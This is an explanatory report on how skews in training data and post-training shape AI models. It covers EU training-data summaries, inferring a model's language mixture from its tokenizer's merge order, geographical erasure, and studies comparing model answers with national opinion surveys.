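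Both companies describe what they filter for but not how much they remove or whose pages this affects. OpenAI was more specific in 2022, when it published word counts from before and after it filtered DALL·E 2's training data.

The summaries also reveal little about differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* uses the same words as the GPT-6 Astra summary to describe the model's text data. Google's single summary covers both chatbots and image generators, so a reader can't tell which pictures went into Gemini 3 Pro Image.

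### Text and images from earlier models

OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised models, some from other companies, to add material in "domains, languages, tasks, or formats" where suitable data were scarce. Google writes that it relied on the publicly available Gemini 3 models and may also have used internal ones. Neither company says how much generated data it used, and the EU template doesn't require this. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the company's use of such data as increasing.

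Generated data can increase or reduce a skew, depending on how the developer prompts the model that produces it. In the imaginary country from earlier, the capital had 20% of the people but 71% of the crawled text. Suppose 30% of a new training set consists of stories by a model trained on that text. If the developer doesn't specify where the stories take place and uses a temperature of 0.5, 86% of them are set in the capital, and the capital's share of the whole training set rises to 76%. If the developer instead specifies places in proportion to their population, the share falls to 56%.

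This corrects only the overall share. If the older model has little information about inland villages, its stories about them will have the same errors and lack of variety as before, and the new model will learn from many more of those stories. Generated text in a scarce language can have the same drawback as text translated from English. The risk is smaller for solving equations or writing code, because a program can often check the answer.

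A company can also collect new material in a small language. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* mentions a partnership with Iceland's government to help preserve Icelandic. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much Icelandic text it gained, or how that amount compares with what its models generate in other small languages.

Training data also includes users' conversations. OpenAI may train on chats from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless users opt out, and Google also uses chats with Gemini. These chats contain everyday language that web crawlers rarely find, but they come only from people who use the product and allow the company to keep the data. Neither company reports a breakdown of these users by country or language.

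### How well developers comply

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 checks for the EU summaries and, in January 2026, searched for summaries to test. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%.

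These scores mainly measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness, although the template requires hardly any detail about licensed data. The Polish project SpeakLeash scored 71%, but it volunteered that its data focused on Polish and EU law and administration and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. For someone who wants to know which languages and subjects a model has learned from, that comment is more useful than a perfectly completed section on licensing. The scores are also partly subjective, because one researcher rated each summary and a second checked the ratings.

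Most of the large companies published summaries around the time enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that 39 had been found by August 7, 2026. The summaries mostly received a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list, and most of those that used Common Crawl didn't state the version.

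The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later grew to 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro both have a C+ for transparency. For usefulness, GPT-6 Astra has a D+ and Gemini 3 Pro has a C. The lab also cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. If the Office insisted on the domain lists, outsiders would learn far more about the crawled data.

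### What the order of merge rules reveals

A model's *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it, can reveal some of what the company does not disclose about its training data. Most developers build theirs by *byte-pair encoding*. The software starts with a sample of text broken into single bytes, which for English are mostly letters, and finds the most common pair of neighbours. It joins the pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Each step adds one *merge*, a rule for joining two tokens, to an ordered list. Companies often publish the list even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

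The order depends on the mix of languages in the sample. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from the order to the mix. Suppose that a tokenizer's sample contains only English and Spanish, and that these pairs occur this often per 1,000 letters (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| d + e | 10 | 26 |
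| i + n | 20 | 6 |

The published list begins with "th", then "de", then "in". Let α be the English share of the sample. Since "th" came before "de", it must have been at least as common:

30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 26(1 − α), so α ≥ 55%

And since "de" came before "in":

10α + 26(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 6(1 − α), so α ≤ 67%

Three merges have narrowed the range for the English share to 55–67%, and each further merge can narrow it more. For real tokenizers, Hayase and colleagues took sample text in 112 languages, plus computer code, and recounted the pairs after every merge. Because their samples weren't the developers' own, no set of shares satisfied every inequality. They used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violated the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

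The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for random guessing. When the tokenizer had learned from web pages but the researchers' samples came from Wikipedia, the error rose to about 1.7 points. An error of that size is small enough to tell a mostly English corpus from a multilingual one, but too large to measure a language with a share of 0.1%.

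The estimates for commercial tokenizers, all released by mid-2024, show a shift towards other languages:

| Tokenizer | Languages other than English | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, also used for GPT-3 | Under 1% | 15% books |
| GPT-3.5, also used for GPT-4 | 3.2% | 63% code |
| Claude 1 | 3.7% | 58% code |
| Gemma (Google) | 28.4% | 13% books |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 68 languages with at least 0.1% each |
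| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% | 6.3% French, 4.8% Arabic |
| Llama 3, new merges only | 48.5% | 30% code |

The percentages are shares of bytes. The usual encoding uses one byte for most English letters, two for a Russian letter and three for a Hindi one, so Russian and Hindi look more common than they would in a count of letters.

### A tokenizer's sample is not the model's

Developers can train a tokenizer on a different mix of data from the model's, and sometimes they clearly do. Meta reported that about 82% of the first LLaMA model's training data came from the web and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 11% web text and 23% books. They suggest that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books, which have a more standard vocabulary. Their language estimates fitted Meta's account much better. They estimated 0.0% each for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi,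 and Meta had listed only languages in Latin or Cyrillic script for the model's Wikipedia data.

A tokenizer can be a misleading guide to the languages in a model's training data, as Llama 3's is. Its developers copied 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added almost 28,000 of their own, mostly to handle non-English languages. That explains the 48.5% in the table, but Meta put the non-English share of Llama 3's actual training data at just over 5%.

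The estimates for GPT-4o also differ from a plain sample of the web. German accounts for 1.8% of its tokenizer's data, slightly less than Dutch at 2.0%, but nearly 6% of the pages in Common Crawl. OpenAI may have adjusted the mix so that the tokenizer would handle many languages efficiently. The 39% is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to work in more languages, but it doesn't reliably show how much text in each language the model was trained on.

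The method also reveals little about groups within a language. Nigerian and American newspapers share nearly all their common letter pairs, so the merge list would barely help distinguish them. Even separating English books from English web pages was much harder than separating languages. A company can also prevent this analysis by keeping its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

### Trade secrets and the public's interest

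The companies' main reason for secrecy is competition. Choosing, cleaning and weighting data takes many expensive experiments, and Goodwin reports that developers fear rivals could use detailed disclosures to copy the results without paying for them. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI argued in court that California's law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. Its lawsuit also claims that the law is too vague, forces the company to share valuable data without compensation, and violates its free-speech rights.

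The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defends the law against that claim. One of its lawyers argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. The digital-policy group Open Future had proposed that the EU require precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticises the AI Office for settling for broad ranges.

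Companies may have legal as well as competitive reasons to be vague. A list of sources would help copyright holders find out whether a company had used their work, which is one of the EU rule's stated purposes. A company facing lawsuits may therefore want to conceal even sources that all its rivals use.

The trade-secret argument is reasonable for exact source weights and filter settings, but much weaker for a table of languages. A rival would gain little from learning that 1.6% of a model's training text was Arabic, but an Arabic speaker choosing a model could use that figure. OpenAI published the weights it gave GPT-3's main data sources in 2020, although it faced less competition then. Companies could report rounded shares for each language and for the host countries of crawled pages, before and after filtering, without revealing how their filters work.

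The good summaries from small developers are only limited evidence that large companies could do the same. Apertus's developers trained it on open data, so they had few secrets to protect. Even full disclosure would leave some questions unanswered, because web pages rarely state their authors' age, income or ethnicity. The lack of this information also limited the audits of C4.

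## Model answers compared with national populations

Even when a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can question its model and compare the answers with facts about real people. The researcher chooses a reference population, such as American adults, collects many answers from the model, and measures how far their distribution is from the population's. Researchers can't tell from this distance alone what caused it, because the training sample, post-training, and the wording of the question all affect the answers.

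### Completing the sentence "I live in"

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, used this method to find the countries that language models underpredict. They gave ten open models, including GPT-2 and copies of LLaMA, the start of a sentence such as "I live in" and compared the probabilities of 127 countries as the next words. The models had trained on English text, so the reference was each country's share of the world's English speakers. For each country they calculated

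ratio = share of English speakers / model's predicted share

They call a ratio above 3 *geographical erasure*.

GPT-2 gave "Canada" nine times the probability of "Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The ratio of a country's share of English speakers to its share of GPT-2's predictions was therefore about 36 times as high for Pakistan as for Canada. If GPT-2 predicted Canada in proportion to its English speakers, Pakistan's ratio would be about 36. Even if GPT-2 predicted Canada six times too often, Pakistan's ratio would be about 6, double the threshold of 3.

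The researchers combined the results for 955 wordings of the prompt. In all ten models, 105 of the countries stayed below the threshold, and Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda exceeded it.

To compare whole models, they added up the countries above the threshold:

erasure = Σ p_population × log(p_population / p_model)

A country with 7% of all English speakers and a predicted share of 1% adds 0.07 × log 7, or 0.14, to the total. For GPT-NeoX, which trained on the Pile, the total across countries was 0.46. It fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced the population figures with counts of how often the Pile mentions each country. Comparing the Pile's mentions with the English-speaking population also gave 0.46, so the model had largely reproduced the proportions in its training data.

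None of these models had gone through post-training, so the training sample is the most likely source of the skew. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody retrained a model on a different mix of countries. Mentions measure how often people write about a country, not how many authors live there. The counts of English speakers are rough because they are often self-reported and include people who speak little English.

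*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) points out that the measure assumes a model's answers should match the population of English speakers. For example, if 10% of English speakers were Indian, the model should complete "I live in" with "India" 10% of the time. A developer who wanted the answers to reflect the world's population would get a different list of erased countries.

Schwöbel and colleagues also gave a small GPT-2 model extra training to lower its erasure score. The score dropped sharply, while the model became only about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text by the standard measure. The extra training corrects only the overall share, not the model's information about each country.

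A model can also overrepresent a minority. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to draw random samples of the US population. In one sample of 200 people, 21% were Black and 44% white, compared with 12% and 58% in the census. A shortage of text by Black Americans would not alone produce this result. Writers may mention race more often when a person isn't white, just as caption writers mention a mechanic's gender more often when she is a woman. Alternatively, post-training may have made the model favour more diverse samples. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

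The model's adults were younger than real American adults. Their median age was 38, close to the census median of 38.8, but the census figure includes children, while everyone in the sample was between 18 and 70.

### Opinion polls as a yardstick

The same method can test opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

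Most of the questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With N options,

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the first, second, third and fourth of four options, respectively. A model that always chooses the first has a distance of 1 (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) and an alignment of 0.67. A model that picks at random has a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. On this measure, a model that always gives the most common answer can score worse than one that answers at random.

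Two of OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. One, davinci, is a base model (pretraining only), and text-davinci-003 had also learned from human ratings.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, was further than davinci from every group in the table, but the gap grew least for liberals and people with high incomes. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, whereas people within every group disagreed. Its lower scores therefore probably reflect mostly a lack of variety in its answers, and to a lesser extent a shift towards liberal views. The comparison is imperfect because text-davinci-003 was developed from a newer base model than davinci.

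The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, which roughly fits the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly. Almost none of those raters were over 65, but that can't fully explain the poor match, because it also appeared in the base models, which weren't trained on raters' judgments. Older people may also write less of the text on the web.

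Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved a little closer to the group's, but none of the gaps between groups disappeared.

### Answering as a Russian

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to many countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This measure ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "disagree" are equally far from "agree strongly".

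The one model tested, a post-trained Anthropic model, gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. For example, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to preferring a strong economy over a good democracy, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians preferred a strong economy.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers closer to that country's, but sometimes overshot. By default, the model gave a 0.8% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that probability rose to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, although 42% of Russians chose it. As in the 27-country study of generated images, naming the country improved the match but didn't reproduce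 the variety within the country.

Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Its pretraining text was mostly in English and its raters were mostly North American, both of which could pull its answers towards American opinion. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers matched. This is weak evidence that the pretraining text was the cause, although they didn't test this directly.

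### The average and the differences within a population

A model can match a country's average opinion while getting every group in the country wrong. To measure this, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, split the quality of a simulated survey into three scores:

- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real and simulated answers.
- *Adaptability* compares the typical difference between two groups in the model with the typical difference in the survey. It is 1 if they are equal and 0.5 if the model halves or doubles it.
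- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the real and simulated distances over all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as zero.

The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a zero on any of the three makes it zero. In this invented example, the groups are the same size and the figures are the shares who trust other people:

| | Students | Workers | Pensioners | Average | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure |
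|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 50% | 10% | 40% | | | |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | none |
| Model B | 10% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

All three models match the average exactly. Model A has no differences between groups, and model B has the right amount of difference but between the wrong groups. Model C makes pensioners the most trusting group instead of the least, yet it gets the maximum structure score and 0.84 overall. The score has this weakness because its structure part measures only how far apart groups are, not which is higher.

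Da Silva and colleagues tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included older results from Mixtral. The questions came from the World Values Survey and covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. The prompts described up to 687 groups, each defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06.

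An accuracy of 0.83 is lower than the score from giving every group the survey's average answer, which was between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question. This baseline did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. Most of the unmodified models made the groups' answers too similar. Nine results exaggerated the differences, but only one of those had a structure correlation above 0.1.

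The researchers also tested *cultural fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on a country's survey answers. They made German and Mexican versions of the six open models, using questions other than the four in the test. Within Mexico, the Mexican versions came 0.038 closer to the average answer, but their overall score fell by 0.010. Within Germany, the German versions' overall score fell by 0.021. Results varied widely, with one model's score on happiness in Germany rising by 0.371, but only 18 of 48 comparisons improved in each country.

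Fine-tuning made the model's answers for different groups within each country more alike. Median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico. This is unsurprising because the training answers came from national totals, which gave a German pensioner and a German student the same target. The study used only four questions and English prompts, so training on each group's own answers in its own language might still give better results.

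*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) makes a theoretical case for using models in place of some human studies. The proof covers only averages, so it would not apply to differences between people with the same average. It also assumes that the training data represent the population, which is in doubt for web text.

### What a model gets from a country's name

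Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined which parts of a prompt help a model simulate survey respondents. The benchmark was 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries. Wang gave two small post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of 685 real respondents from each country and asked how each person would answer. The table gives the median correlation, across questions, between real and simulated country averages.

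| Information in Qwen's prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full description (20 characteristics) | 0.44 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |

The country's name accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve it. A wrong country name reduced the match with the respondents' real country, so the model responded to the name. On questions with a normal scale, the correlation was 0.34 with a wrong name, 0.40 with no name and 0.56 with the right one.

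Qwen could barely predict individuals' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between real and simulated answers was at most 0.028, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. Qwen's answers also varied only about 60% as much as real ones.

Wang concludes that the model attaches one expectation to each country and doesn't revise it for the person described. That expectation could come from published surveys, news or stereotypes, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may use personal details better.

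A country's average answer can also be estimated by averaging those of its neighbours. This ranked countries about as well as Qwen did and estimated their averages much more accurately, with a typical error of 6% of the answer scale compared with 18% for Qwen. However, it requires survey data from the neighbouring countries.

### Separating the sample from post-training

Comparing a base model with its own post-trained version helps locate the cause, because both learned from the same pretraining corpus. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three pairs of open models, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, the models answered in free text as individual respondents, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, the models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option.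 The figures are average Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Answering, base | Answering, post-trained | Estimating, base | Estimating, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made the models worse at answering like a population but mostly better at describing one. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than choosing the four options equally often, which would score 0.582. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, the base models beat that baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Part of their advantage may therefore come from giving varied answers rather than from matching the population's answers.

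The base models also showed differences between groups at about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Da Silva and colleagues found mostly the opposite in the models they tested, probably because the studies used different questions and groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues mostly compared groups such as Democrats and Republicans on economic policy, where stereotypes are strong, whereas most people have no stereotype of how happy married, employed Germans are.

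Each base model and its post-trained version share a corpus, so the extra error in the post-trained models can't come from the pretraining sample. Some of it may come from differences in the prompts, since the base models continued an interview and the post-trained models followed an instruction. The base models' error is harder to explain. Sampling bias may be part of it, but the survey dates from 2019, and the model that sorted the answers made mistakes.

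In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) stated the right distribution in the prompt, so the results didn't depend on what the model had learned about people. They asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 trials. Raising the decoding temperature wouldn't solve this, because on some of their tests a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

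The study then followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated distribution.

| Stage of training | Error |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The version of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.540, compared with 0.203 for the base version. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version with much more pretraining, aimed at computer code, had an error of 0.168.

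The post-trained models could still describe opinions that were missing from their own answers. On 100 Pew questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when Jang and colleagues had it answer as simulated respondents and pooled the results, but 0.22 when they asked it for the percentages directly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) also found that a model's stated distribution was closer in shape to human opinion than the probabilities behind its own answers. A narrow set of answers is therefore weak evidence that the training sample lacked other views.

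### How raters' preferences favour typical answers

In one common form of post-training, people compare or score a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar text, and that this reduces variety even if the training works perfectly. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that raters tended to consider the more typical answer (the one more probable under a base model) more helpful.

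The researchers write the reward for an answer y as

reward(y) = true quality + α × log p_base(y)

where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the best possible result of that training is

p_trained(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

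This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model expresses one view with 70% probability and another with 30%, and γ is 5. The odds rise from 2.33:1 to about 69:1, so the first view's probability becomes 98.6%. This can happen even if the raters don't agree with that view, as long as they prefer the kind of answer that was already more common in the corpus. Post-training can therefore amplify a skew that began in the sample.

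The evidence for α has another possible explanation. The paired answers were equally correct, but a typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. The argument also applies only to training on ratings, whereas OLMo 2's error had already grown after training on example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

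As a partial remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The method can't recover views or people missing from the pretraining corpus.

### How much the form of the question matters

Survey tests usually force a model to choose a lettered or numbered option, and this format can change the result. In Wang's study, Qwen ranked the 30 countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. On one of them, which asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. Ten of the 11 questions used reversed scales, on which a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompts gave only the numbers. When Wang also described the two ends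 of the scale in words, the country's name improved the ranking whether or not the scale was reversed.

A ranking of the countries or groups closest to a model is unreliable unless it holds across several question formats. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with reordered options and other prompts and got similar results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found no sign that its 23 models favoured options by position, but it presented the options in only one order. The effect of post-training on the variety of answers is better supported, because Grief-Albert and colleagues found it in free text as well as in the probabilities of the options.

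Multiple-choice surveys also differ from ordinary chatbot use. The models Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely chose "refused" when it was an option, but a chatbot may decline to take sides or explain several views when a user asks about abortion. A leaning that appears in multiple-choice answers may be much weaker in conversation, or take another form, such as the order in which the chatbot presents arguments.

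### Whether a model should mirror public opinion

A model can serve people well without matching public opinion. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise, because a model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices. It would also give false answers to factual questions as often as people do. A model also cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on questions that divide them.

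Even where it is reasonable for a model to reflect public opinion, a single answer can't be representative. If 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, a chatbot that mirrored them would argue for the policy to some users and against it to others. Explaining both positions and how many people hold each would probably serve most users better. Post-trained models seem well suited to this. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models for percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 had a distance of 0.267, lower than any other model in their study.

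The match between a model's answers and a population's matters much more when model outputs stand in for people, as in simulated surveys or product tests with invented customers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with people in situations that required choosing an action. The gap between models and people was largest where people were most evenly divided, and for many models it came close to 50 percentage points, the maximum possible in an even split. Surveys are most useful in these cases because the answer isn't obvious in advance.
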